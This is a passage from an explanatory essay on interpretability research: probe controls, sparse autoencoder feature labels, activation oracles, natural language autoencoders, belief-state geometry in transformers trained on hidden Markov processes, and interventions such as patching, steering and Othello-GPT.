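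A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a difference, called selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer barely changed accuracy on the real task but made it much easier to memorize the random tags. The choice between accuracy and selectivity can also change the conclusion. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second, 31.4 against 26.0.

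*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control accuracy measures only the probe. Its own method scored 74% on random tags, which made the method look unselective, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. If the score depended only on the probe, the probe should be able to learn the random tags from any activations. But the tags depend on the word's identity, which some activations encode more clearly than others. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the activations.

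Researchers still use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability for AI safety, presents them as a standard baseline. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) adapted the idea to geography by shuffling the correct answers ten times, retraining the probe each time, and calculating how much smaller the probe's error was with the real answers than with the shuffled ones.

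The right control depends on which shortcut the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would help when researchers copied them into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could have done well by recognizing only an activation's position. The paper therefore shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position. It measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one (0.5 is chance). All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

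This is good evidence that the probes used more than position. But a control can only rule out a shortcut that someone has thought of, and recognizing position as a possible shortcut took some knowledge of how the data arose.

### Naming features after finding them

With a probe, the analyst has to decide what to look for. Sparse autoencoders let researchers look for features without choosing any properties in advance. They are small networks that rewrite a list of activations as a combination of a few directions from a large stock. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) sets out the standard form, in which an encoder calculates how active each feature is and a decoder uses the result to rebuild the activations:

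z = ReLU(W_enc(a − b₁) + b₂)

â = W_dec z + b₁

Here a is the original list of activations, z contains the activity of each feature, and â is the reconstruction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to minimize the squared difference between a and â. A common version keeps only the k largest numbers in z and sets the rest to zero, so the autoencoder reconstructs each list of activations from only k features. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction in activation space.

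The steps so far don't involve describing the environment. The texts that produce the activations come from it, and a different collection of texts might lead to different features. But researchers could carry out every step on a network trained on texts in an undeciphered script.

Researchers bring in the environment when they name the features. There may be tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually collect the passages that activate each one most strongly and ask a language model what those passages have in common. To score the resulting label, they can take other passages and mark some words that activate the feature and some that don't. Another language model then uses only the label to judge which markings are correct.

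A feature label's score measures how well the label predicts where the feature will be active in text. A label that names something in the world and a label that names the words people use to write about it would usually predict the same passages, so the score doesn't show which of the two the feature stands for.

A language model that labels another network's features can add content that the network lacks. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an untrained language model. One feature's most activating passages were about tennis coaches, equipment for medical training, and running shoes, and the feature was active on the word "trainers" in each. Its label began "Nouns denoting people who train others". The labelling model had learned that trainers are often people, but the untrained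 network had learned nothing about people or shoes.

### One neuron in several collections of text

The label also depends on which passages the labeller sees. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined which sentences most strongly activated particular neurons in the last layer of BERT, a 2018 language model. The 624,712 sentences came from four collections: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels.

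Among the Quora questions, neuron 221 responded most to questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, it responded to historical events, or perhaps to sentences that begin with a date. Its top sentences from novels included characters taking objects out of a briefcase, a pocket and a coat. A researcher with only one of these collections could have confidently given the neuron a label that did not fit the others.

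To find out how common this was, the team gave annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether they saw a pattern. Some sets contained the sentences that most activated a neuron, some contained the sentences furthest along a random direction, and some were chosen at random. The annotators didn't know whether a set was random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
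|---|---|
| 25 neurons | 80% |
| 33 random directions | 82% |
| 29 random selections | 14% |

Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. The result for random directions is at least as damaging, because it means a clear pattern among the top sentences isn't evidence that the researcher has found a special direction.

Bolukbasi and colleagues' explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction are likely to be neighbours with something in common. Each collection occupies its own region of the space, so the same direction has a different group of neighbours at its far end in each collection. The annotators may also have seen patterns that weren't there, since some reported far more than others.

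The team did find signs of more general directions. Within a given collection, for 23% to 30% of the neuron-word pairs they examined, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. This held in all four collections for only 1.9% of the pairs, which is still much more than expected by chance.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results may avoid the illusion because it studies neurons that predict one particular next word and draws its examples from varied text. It notes that a neuron could still mislead if it reached its maximum activation in only one kind of text. Using varied text is a good precaution, but researchers have to choose which kinds to include based on what they think the network will encounter.

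The BERT result concerns how analysts discover a neuron's content, since the neuron was the same in every test and only the analyst's evidence changed. But theories of what determines content could help to interpret the result. BERT learned from Wikipedia and books, not from Quora, so on a view like Shea's, the pattern in the Quora questions about songs is the least plausible candidate for the neuron's content. To apply that view, an analyst would have to know which texts the network learned from.

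### Labels for untrained networks

Sparse autoencoders might avoid the illusion if they find better directions than single neurons or random ones. Heap and colleagues tested whether the usual scores would show this. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. For some versions they replaced every weight with random noise of the same average size and spread, for others they kept the trained word embeddings and randomized the rest, and for others they used the model's original weights from before training. As a control, they ran the trained models with new random numbers in place of the embedding each time a word appeared, so that no word had a consistent identity.

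Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the layer had activations, and used only 32 at a time. The team scored labels for 100 features from each autoencoder. In the largest model, the AUROC scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was clearer in smaller models.

An earlier study by Bricken and colleagues found that such scores did separate a trained model from a random one, but their models had only one layer. Another study found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. When the input is text, a random network passes on the identity of each word in scrambled form, and an autoencoder can recover it because each word is rare. Heap and colleagues point out that useful concepts in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces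 at once, may not be rare in the way that many concepts in language are.

The features did differ in a way the scores didn't measure. In every layer of the random networks, a typical feature responded to one word or very few. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some of these features still had accurate labels. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that a high average score doesn't show that autoencoders have found anything the network learned, not that autoencoders fail on trained networks.

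Their test resembles the random function that Li and colleagues proposed as a check on whether a world model is learned. By the lenient standard on which carrying information is enough, a feature in a random network represents the word "trainers" and its high labelling score is correct, but on a theory that requires training or selection, the same feature represents nothing. The test therefore shows that the score can't distinguish a feature that has a function from one that doesn't. The score is evidence of correlation, and any further claim about content needs other support.

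### Tools that answer in words

Some newer tools use a language model to describe activations directly. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its input and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about the instructions a model had received, such as what tone it should use. Others were yes-or-no questions from existing labelled datasets, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to give the words before or after the ones that produced the activations.

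The correct answers came from labels that people had already supplied or from the surrounding text. An oracle is therefore much like a probe that accepts any question in English, and it still depends on labels. It can also use what it learned about the world as an ordinary language model. This helps it answer questions beyond its training, but makes it hard to tell whether an answer reflects the oracle's knowledge or that of the model being studied.

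Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this with questions about facts such as a country's currency. An earlier trained method of the same kind answered 64% correctly on average from the activations of a Llama model, and the same model also answered 64% correctly when given only the original text and the question. With a Ministral model, using the text alone scored 68%, against 61% from the activations. The team could also reconstruct much of the input text from the activations and answer many of the questions from the reconstruction. When the model that described the activations had information that the model under study lacked, it tended to make up answers from that information. If an analyst asks an oracle what a network represents about a country, the answer may therefore describe the oracle's own model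 of the environment.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on information that wasn't in the text. They trained models on facts about 100 invented people, prompted them with only a person's name, and asked the oracle for details such as the person's favourite food. For three openly available models, the full training raised the oracle's accuracy from about 5% to 14%, and for Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%. In another test, models had learned to give hints about a secret word without revealing it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. So oracles can sometimes find information that the input doesn't contain, but they are usually wrong on these tests. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that oracles often answer even when their confidence is low.

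An oracle's failure to mention something also isn't good evidence that the activation doesn't represent it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle can put into words. Vague answers are another problem. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (2026) cites a study of safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check.

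Natural language autoencoders try to do without labelled answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The objective is to make the reconstruction accurate:

error = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

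Here h is the activation, V(h) is the description and R(V(h)) is the reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) observes that this method uses ordinary English in place of the sparse autoencoder's set of features, so nobody has to label features afterward.

But the objective doesn't require the words to have their normal meanings. A private code would work just as well if the second model could decode it. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the model under study, the descriptions were nonsense, so they first trained both parts on summaries of the input text written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. They later penalized descriptions that moved too far from this starting point. The English vocabulary, and its use to describe the text, come from that initial training. Some alternatives restrict the vocabulary further. For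 example, *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) scores candidate phrases against an activation and uses the source text to help generate them.

After the initial training on summaries, the descriptions accounted for 30% to 40% of the variation among activations, and further training raised this to between 60% and 80%. But descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction can still be false. For a text about a historical dynasty, an autoencoder might produce a description that includes a king the text doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such false claims usually fit the theme of the text, and that claims which recur across neighbouring words are more likely to be true.

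*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) suggests why errors persist. It scored descriptions by how well a model could reconstruct an activation from them. With 40 activations to choose from, this score matched a description to the right one 95% of the time. But the original description scored higher than a fluent version with one, two or four false claims only 56% to 64% of the time. Training rewards a description for distinguishing its activation from others, which it can do while being wrong about details.

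A description can also improve reconstruction by quoting the input. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a version that received activations from 12 consecutive positions. On average, its descriptions repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) from the text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. The last 12 tokens alone, with no description, accounted for 64% of the variation, compared with about 80% for the full method. The paper doesn't treat this as a major problem at present, because the descriptions still did well on its other tests. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) changed the objective so that a description has to fit a range of possible activations instead of predicting a single one. They report that false claims then increase less during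 training.

Researchers can check what a description claims about the input by reading the input, which is how they know that the text never mentioned the king. Claims about anything the input doesn't contain are much harder to check. Karvonen and colleagues could mark their oracle's answers about favourite foods because they had invented the people and written the facts about them.

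## What can be attributed when the source of the data is fully known?

Researchers can also create a network's whole environment by writing a program that generates every sequence the network trains on. They then know the program's hidden state at each step and how that state produces the output. If facts about the environment are enough to determine what an activation represents, they should determine it in this case.

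### The mess3 process

Researchers often use a program called mess3 for this, a hidden Markov model with three states. At each step it stays in its current state 90% of the time and moves to each of the other two 5% of the time. It then prints a letter that depends on the state it has reached. State 1 prints A 85% of the time, and B and C 7.5% of the time each. State 2 favours B in the same way, and state 3 favours C.

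Someone who knows all this but sees only the letters can't be sure which state the program is in. The best they can do is to calculate a probability for each state, given the letters so far. This probability distribution, η, is the belief state. To update it, they need a matrix for each letter, which contains the probability of making each move and then printing that letter. This is the matrix for A:

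| | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From state 1 | 0.765 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 |
| From state 2 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 |
| From state 3 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 |

The first entry is 0.9 × 0.85, the probability of staying in state 1 and then printing A. If T(x) is the matrix for letter x, the update rule is

η′ = ηT(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT(x))

The new belief is the old belief multiplied by the matrix for the observed letter, then divided by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

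Before any letters appear, each state has a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first letter is A. Multiplying by the matrix for A gives (0.2833, 0.025, 0.025), and dividing by the sum, 0.3333, gives the new belief (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If the second letter is B, multiplying by the matrix for B gives (0.0579, 0.0967, 0.0085), and dividing by the sum, 0.1632, gives (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). State 2 is now the most likely, but state 1 is still plausible because the program rarely changes state and sometimes prints an unusual letter. If B had come before A, the first two probabilities would be swapped, so an ideal predictor has to track the order of the letters as well as how many of each there are.

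Each belief can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one state. The beliefs reached after different sequences form a fractal. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to predict the next letter of mess3 sequences. To look for the fractal inside it, they trained a linear probe to predict the ideal belief from the 64 activations in the last layer. The probe's outputs reproduced the fractal.

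The probe's flexibility alone does not explain this result. When the team shuffled which belief went with which sequence, the best probe placed every activation near the centre of the triangle. A probe trained on 20% of the examples also worked on the other 80%, and the pattern became sharper as the network trained.

The fit isn't perfect, and more training may not make it so. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 similar networks on mess3 for ten times as long, and the probe's error kept falling. In one network trained for a hundred times as long, the error eventually rose again and began to level off. A transformer of limited size can't calculate these beliefs exactly, so the activations may be settling on an approximation of the Bayesian belief. This result comes from only one network, but it suggests that even here the content "a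 59.3% chance of state 2" is a little too precise.

### Several hidden processes

Mess3 is a very simple environment, whereas most environments have parts. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five hidden processes side by side, three of them versions of mess3. They gave each of the 432 combinations of outputs its own symbol. Nothing in the data showed that a symbol such as 347 stood for five outputs.

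An ideal predictor can track each process with two numbers, so five separate beliefs take ten. A single belief about every combination of states would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242. To see which the transformer used, the team measured how many dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in its activations, and found 11. By this measure, separate beliefs should need 10 and a joint belief 135, so the network had evidently divided its environment into parts.

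The network also represented the five processes separately when doing so was slightly wrong. In another version, random symbols replaced a fifth of the real ones. If an observer can't tell which symbols are real, its beliefs about each process should depend on its beliefs about the others, so keeping them separate loses information. The network still settled close to the separate form. With more noise, it began with about ten dimensions and used more only later in training.

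In these experiments the processes ran independently or in a chain. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, studied two simulated agents that each receive the other's outputs as inputs. They trained a transformer to predict the whole exchange. Linear probes recovered the ideal beliefs about each agent's hidden state with an R² (the share of variation that a prediction accounts for) of at least 0.992, where 1 is perfect. When the team replaced the network's belief about one agent with a different belief, its predictions moved about 98% of the way to those that fit the new belief.

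### Larger models and more natural text

All these networks were trained only on the invented process. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary language models form such beliefs while reading. They gave six openly available models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of which were newly designed and so unlikely to be in the training data. The language models had to work out both how each process behaved and what state it was in.

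At the best layer, probes recovered the ideal beliefs with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. The team had chosen processes that the models could predict well, so this range may not hold for others. These scores also overstate how much the models had inferred. A model could predict fairly well by remembering only the last few letters, and the output of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, was typically as accurate as that of a predictor that remembered three to five letters.

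To test whether the activations contained more than this, Balcells and colleagues made simplified sequences in which each letter depended only on the one before it, or on nothing. They then used the activations from these sequences to predict the beliefs that the full process would imply. In three of the four families of process, the R² was surprisingly high, even though the simplified sequences had no longer-range pattern to infer. Activations from the real sequences did better in most cases, and by the widest margin where the theory implied they should, so this difference is better evidence for belief states than the high R² is.

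Decoding a belief from a network's activations also doesn't show how the network arrived at it. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, compared 12 language models with several known prediction methods on 75 hidden Markov models, and no single method matched the language models throughout. They also trained a one-layer transformer on one three-state process. It attended mainly to a few recent observations, and its output weights almost exactly matched those of the best linear predictor that uses only the last eight. So a network can predict such data well by looking back at a fixed number of observations each time, without updating a running belief. Its activations could still closely match the ideal beliefs if older observations make little difference.

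Natural text is much harder to study because nobody can write down its hidden variables. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) solved this by adding one. Jerpelea chose eight unrelated directions from a sparse autoencoder for the language model Gemma-2-2B, and added one of them to the model's activations as it wrote each token (a word or piece of a word). The hidden variable was which direction was active. It stayed the same 95% of the time and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring of eight. Jerpelea then trained a second, smaller model from scratch on about 102 million tokens of the resulting text.

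An ideal observer, who knows the ring and how each direction affects Gemma's writing, can name the active direction 76% of the time. A probe on the smaller model named it 58% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing, and recovered the observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49. Most of that R² doesn't depend on having learned how the variable moves. Another model, trained on text in which the variable jumped to any of the other seven values, reached 0.41 on the same documents. It could detect the traces that each direction leaves in recent text, and only the remaining 0.08 seems to come from having learned the ring.

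### One process, many generators

In each of these experiments, the researchers compared the activations with beliefs about the hidden states of their own program. But infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences with the same probabilities, as Shai and colleagues acknowledged in 2024.

For example, mess3 moves to a new state and then prints a letter. Suppose we reverse the order, so that the program prints a letter that depends on its current state and then moves. If each state is equally likely at the start, the two programs print every possible sequence with exactly the same probability. But they imply different beliefs about the hidden state:

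| Letters so far | Belief if the program moves, then prints | Belief if the program prints, then moves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% |
| A | 85.0%, 7.5%, 7.5% | 77.3%, 11.4%, 11.4% |
| A, B | 35.5%, 59.3%, 5.2% | 35.2%, 55.4%, 9.4% |

Each number in the last column is 0.05 plus 0.85 times the corresponding number in the middle column. A linear probe can therefore recover either set of beliefs equally well, so we can't use its R² to choose between them.

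If two laboratories train identical networks, one with each program, and the programs happen to generate the same letters, the networks will end up with the same weights and activations. The two networks could still represent different things on a theory that bases content on the history of the environment, such as Nicholas Shea's, but not on a narrow theory. An analyst who had only the networks couldn't tell which laboratory each came from.

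Even an analyst who wrote the program still has to decide what an activation represents. In the first laboratory, the beliefs in the last column are also correct as forecasts of the program's next state, so the same activation carries both a belief about the present state and a forecast of the next one.

We could also split state 1 into 1a and 1b, and have the program choose between them at random whenever it would be in state 1, without affecting the letters. The ideal belief in 1a is always half the ideal belief in state 1. A probe for 1a would therefore succeed as well as a probe for state 1, even though the network could not have learned the difference between 1a and 1b from its training.

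Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any pair of sequences that unfold together can be described as the outputs of two agents responding to each other. For example, the melody and bass line of a song can be described this way even if one person wrote both. Finding separate beliefs about two agents inside a network is therefore not enough to show that the network learned from two agents.

A natural response is to choose the simplest generator, although the simplest description of some processes isn't a hidden Markov model. Simplicity can favor the description with two agents, which can save a lot of memory. If each agent has three states and one of them has two possible outputs, an ideal predictor needs at most 7 numbers to track them separately, compared with 17 for a joint belief.

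Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, used a more general model. It has the same update rule, but the entries of its vectors and matrices need not be probabilities and can even be negative, as long as every sequence of observations has a probability of at least zero and the probabilities of all sequences of the same length add up to 1.

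The Bloch Walk process produces sequences of four different symbols. The mathematics of a single qubit, the quantum version of a bit, can generate it, but no hidden Markov model with a finite number of states can. Predicting it requires only two numbers, which give a position inside a disc. The Moon process has no finite hidden Markov model or finite quantum generator, but a more general model can generate it with vectors of three numbers.

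Ordinary neural networks trained on these processes learned the compact version. Riechers and colleagues compared the angles between pairs of ideal vectors with the angles between the corresponding points that a linear map recovered from the activations. The two sets of angles agreed with an R² of at least 0.99. For an approximate classical model that remembers the last three symbols, R² was between 0.42 and 0.56 for the Bloch Walk and 0.36 for the Moon process.

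The experiment doesn't show that the networks represent their environment as quantum, although Riechers and colleagues describe the networks as discovering a quantum or "post-quantum" model of the data. A hidden Markov model with infinitely many states could also generate the Bloch Walk, and the position in the disc is a linear summary of the beliefs about those states too. It is safer to conclude that networks learn whatever small set of numbers is enough for prediction. Riechers and colleagues say in a footnote that these numbers don't always amount to a probability distribution over hidden variables.

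### Hidden states or future tokens?

If the numbers needn't describe hidden states, perhaps the activations represent only what the network will see next. This is hard to rule out for mess3, because the probability that the next letter is A is always 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in state 1, and the same holds for B and C with states 2 and 3. Anything that encodes the belief linearly therefore also encodes the next-letter prediction linearly, and vice versa. The experiment with five processes has the same limitation, because the ideal belief about each process corresponds exactly to a prediction of its next output.

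In other processes, two observers can make the same prediction about the next symbol while holding different beliefs about the state of the source. One program that Shai and colleagues used in 2024 prints two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. Someone who knows that the first random bit is coming and someone who knows that the second is coming will both give the next bit a 50% chance of being 1. But they have different beliefs about where the program is in its cycle, so they also have different beliefs about later bits.

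A transformer trained on this process kept such beliefs apart. The distances between the beliefs a probe recovered from it matched the distances between the ideal beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but matched the distances between predictions of the next bit with an R² of only 0.31. The probe needed activations from all the layers, presumably because the last layer keeps only what the network needs to predict the next bit. Balcells and colleagues also found that, in two of their four families of process, activations contained more information about the ideal beliefs than the next-letter probabilities did.

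So the activations represent more than the next token, but they might still represent only tokens, including later ones. Riechers and colleagues explain that each point in the compact geometry corresponds to a probability distribution over all possible futures. In the simplest model of a process, two beliefs that give the same probabilities for every future are the same belief. A complete set of predictions about future tokens therefore contains the same information as a belief about the hidden states, and no probe can find one without the other.

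The difference matters if the hidden state has an effect that never appears in the network's input. Suppose the mess3 program also turns on a red lamp whenever it is in state 1. The network's activations seem to represent something about the cause of the red light if they represent the hidden state, but not if they represent future letters. A researcher could use the activations to guess whether the lamp is on, but only because the researcher knows how the program controls it. Training would have produced the same network without the lamp.

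Shea's theory gives some reason to say that the transformer represents future letters rather than the source's hidden states. Unlike the frog, whose task is to catch flies, the transformer only has to predict letters, so the source's hidden state affects its success only by affecting the letters. The hidden states do explain why so few numbers are enough to predict so many letters, and therefore why the network could learn the process, but any equivalent generator of the same size would explain this equally well.

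### Working backwards from the geometry

So far the researchers knew the process and used it to work out what geometry to look for. In 2024, Shai and colleagues proposed that the reverse should also be possible. An analyst would study the geometry of a network trained on natural data, whose source nobody can write down, and infer what hidden variables the network had learned. They presented this as a consequence of their theory and didn't test it.

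Some steps in this direction need no prior model of the environment. In the experiment with five processes, anyone could have found that 11 dimensions accounted for nearly all the variation in the activations, without knowing how many processes there were. An analyst who tried this on an unfamiliar network would at least learn that it tracks something fairly simple. But to find out which dimensions belong to which process, the team varied the outputs of one process while keeping those of the others fixed, which requires knowing what the processes are.

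Jerpelea's ring comes closer to the reverse inference. Jerpelea averaged the smaller model's activations for each of the eight hidden values and checked whether the averages formed a ring. At first they seemed to, in the right order. But after the variable moves, the activations may still contain traces of its previous value. That value is always a neighbour, so the traces alone would pull neighbouring averages together. When Jerpelea used only the text before the variable first moved, the ring was no longer visible in the two main dimensions of variation.

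The ring was still there in less prominent dimensions. Of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight values on a ring, the true order best fitted the average activations for each value, accounting for 38% of the variation among them. Someone who suspected a ring could therefore have worked out the order from the activations, but only if they knew which value was active at each point in the text, because calculating the averages requires those labels. Jerpelea had planted the variable and so had the labels.

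The reverse inference also assumes that networks encode beliefs linearly, which they don't have to. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that perfectly predicts the process with two random bits without encoding the beliefs linearly. The inference also assumes that a layer has enough dimensions to hold the beliefs. Even for a realistic board game, the ideal beliefs would have more dimensions than a layer has activations, so the network would have to compress them, and it isn't clear what the compressed geometry would look like.

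The tendency to divide the environment into parts can also mislead an analyst. The network trained on noisy symbols kept its five beliefs separate although they should have depended on one another. An analyst who knew nothing about the source and inferred its structure from those activations would probably have wrongly concluded that the environment consisted of independent parts.

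## Does intervening on a state settle what it represents?

The probes that recovered beliefs about mess3 show that a network's activations contain enough information to work those beliefs out, but not that the network uses it. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare the problem to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might be able to work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word.

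Each layer of a network passes on much of what it receives, so its activations probably contain a lot of information that nothing later responds to. To find out whether a network uses the information a probe has found, researchers perform an intervention, in which they change the activations and see how the output changes.

### Patching and steering

The simplest intervention is ablation, which disables one or more units. If the network then gets worse at a task, the units helped it do that task. However, a single unit often carries information about several properties, so it can be hard to tell which information the network has lost.

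Activation patching is more precise. In Millière and Buckner's example, a researcher runs a language model on "The capital of France is" and stores the activations. The researcher then runs the model on "The capital of Germany is", which produces "Berlin", and runs the Germany prompt again with one component's activations replaced by those stored from the France prompt. If the answer changes to "Paris", that component carries information about the country, and the model uses that information to answer.

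Steering adds a multiple of some direction d to the activations:

a′ = a + αd

A common choice for d is the difference between the average activations for two kinds of input, scaled to a length of 1:

d = (μ₂ − μ₁) / ‖μ₂ − μ₁‖

Researchers can also steer a model with a feature from a sparse autoencoder. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues found a feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that was active for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model's output mentioned the bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have, and even identified the model as the bridge.

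A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one. The philosopher Cameron Yetman points out in *Representation in large language models* that networks often have several components that could each produce the same behaviour, so changing one of them may have no effect even if it normally contributes.

### Use as a condition on representation

Harding's three conditions for representation (information, use and possible misrepresentation) apply to one property and one task at a time. A probe can test only the information condition, and interventions test the use condition.

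Yetman proposes four jointly sufficient conditions for a state R to represent something, z: R carries information about z, the system can exploit this information, exploiting it enables the system to behave robustly in ways related to z, and R is part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour. Unlike Harding, Yetman doesn't tie representation to one task. A map of Toronto, for example, explains how someone gets between any two points in the city, not just how they make one journey.

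Yetman leaves out misrepresentation partly because an accurate map can reliably lead to failure if someone always holds it upside down. This is a good reason not to equate accuracy with success, but it doesn't show that a state could represent something without being able to misrepresent it.

These conditions can show that a state represents something without showing what it represents. Yetman allows z to be part of the environment or part of the input, and takes no position on whether language models represent the world or only text. A unit that meets the conditions for dogs' heads will also meet them for any pattern of pixels that always occurs with dogs' heads.

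Harding has a further test that can sometimes separate two properties, Z and Y. If a probe for Y makes the same predictions as before after an intervention on the information about Z, the network carries the two pieces of information separately. But if the same direction is best for both dogs' heads and the pixel pattern, no intervention on that direction can change the information about one without changing the information about the other.

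### Information that doesn't guide the output

In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) show how large the gap can be between the information in a model's internal states and the model's use of it. They gave eight language models written descriptions of engineering sketches, which listed shapes and their coordinates. They trained probes to assign each pair of shapes one of eight relations, such as "parallel", "tangent" or "no constraint". They then asked the models to choose among the same eight labels.

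They scored the probes and the models' own answers by macro-F1. This gives each of the eight relations a score that falls when a classifier misses the relation or reports it wrongly, then averages the eight scores. The probes scored between 0.68 and 0.73, where chance is 0.125. The models' own answers scored between 0.03 and 0.34. One model, Mistral-7B, answered "coincident" for 99.8% of the pairs. Correcting for such preferences helped, but the models' answers still scored at most 0.38.

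In three of the models, the team tried steering by adding the direction from "no constraint" to "parallel". Even at the greatest strength, this changed the answer to "parallel" in at most 7% of cases, which was no better than random directions achieved. The team also tried patching. They added noise to one shape's activations, then restored the original activations at the fourth layer. This brought back the probe's original prediction in 75% to 84% of the cases where the noise had changed it. Because the test measured the probe's prediction rather than the model's, it shows that information about the shape reaches the place where the probe reads it, but it isn't evidence that the model uses that information.

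When the team fine-tuned three models on only 400 labelled pairs, the models' scores rose from between 0.09 and 0.14 to between 0.64 and 0.70. As Liang and colleagues acknowledge, fine-tuning can change what a model represents as well as what it reports, so the rise doesn't show that the models already represented the relations and only had to learn to report them. The models might also use the information in some task that the team didn't try, so the safest conclusion is that they failed Harding's second condition for the task of naming the relations.

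### Othello-GPT

The best-known interventions of this kind concern the game Othello, which is played on an 8 by 8 board that starts with two black and two white discs in the centre. Players take turns placing a disc of their own colour. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in lists of Othello moves such as "F5, D6, C3". Each of the 60 playable squares was one token. The data contained no description of the board, the disc colours or the two players. The main training set contained 20 million games of random legal moves.

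After training, the move the network rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorizing games can't explain this, because a new network still had an error rate of only 0.02% on ordinary games when its training data left out every game that began with C5. Those games make up a quarter of all possible games.

The team then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The lowest error rate for linear probes was 20.4%, not much better than the 26.7% they achieved on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer reached 1.7% at the best layer of Othello-GPT, but never got below 25% on the random network. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT had a representation of the board, but not a linear one.

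In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein describe another possible explanation. The activations might record only the list of moves, and a probe that had learned the rules during its own training could then compute the board from that list. The poor results on the random network are some evidence against this, but they don't show that the trained network uses the board.

To test for use, Li and colleagues changed the activations so that the probe reported a different board. For example, they might change E6 from white to black and leave every other square alone. They did this with repeated small steps:

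a′ = a − α ∂L/∂a

Here L measures how far the probe's output is from the altered board, so each step moves the activations towards values that the probe decodes as that board. Changing one layer was unlikely to be enough, because later layers also take in unaltered information about earlier moves. The team therefore changed the activations in a chosen starting layer and every layer after it.

If the network uses its representation of the board, its predictions should now fit the rules for the altered board. The team counted how many squares the network wrongly treated as legal or illegal moves, and compared this with the number of errors in its original predictions, judged against the altered board. They found that they could use the representation to control the network's output. This is much better evidence than the probe alone, because if the probe had computed the board itself, we would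 have no reason to expect the network's predictions to change in the right way.

### "Black" or "mine"?

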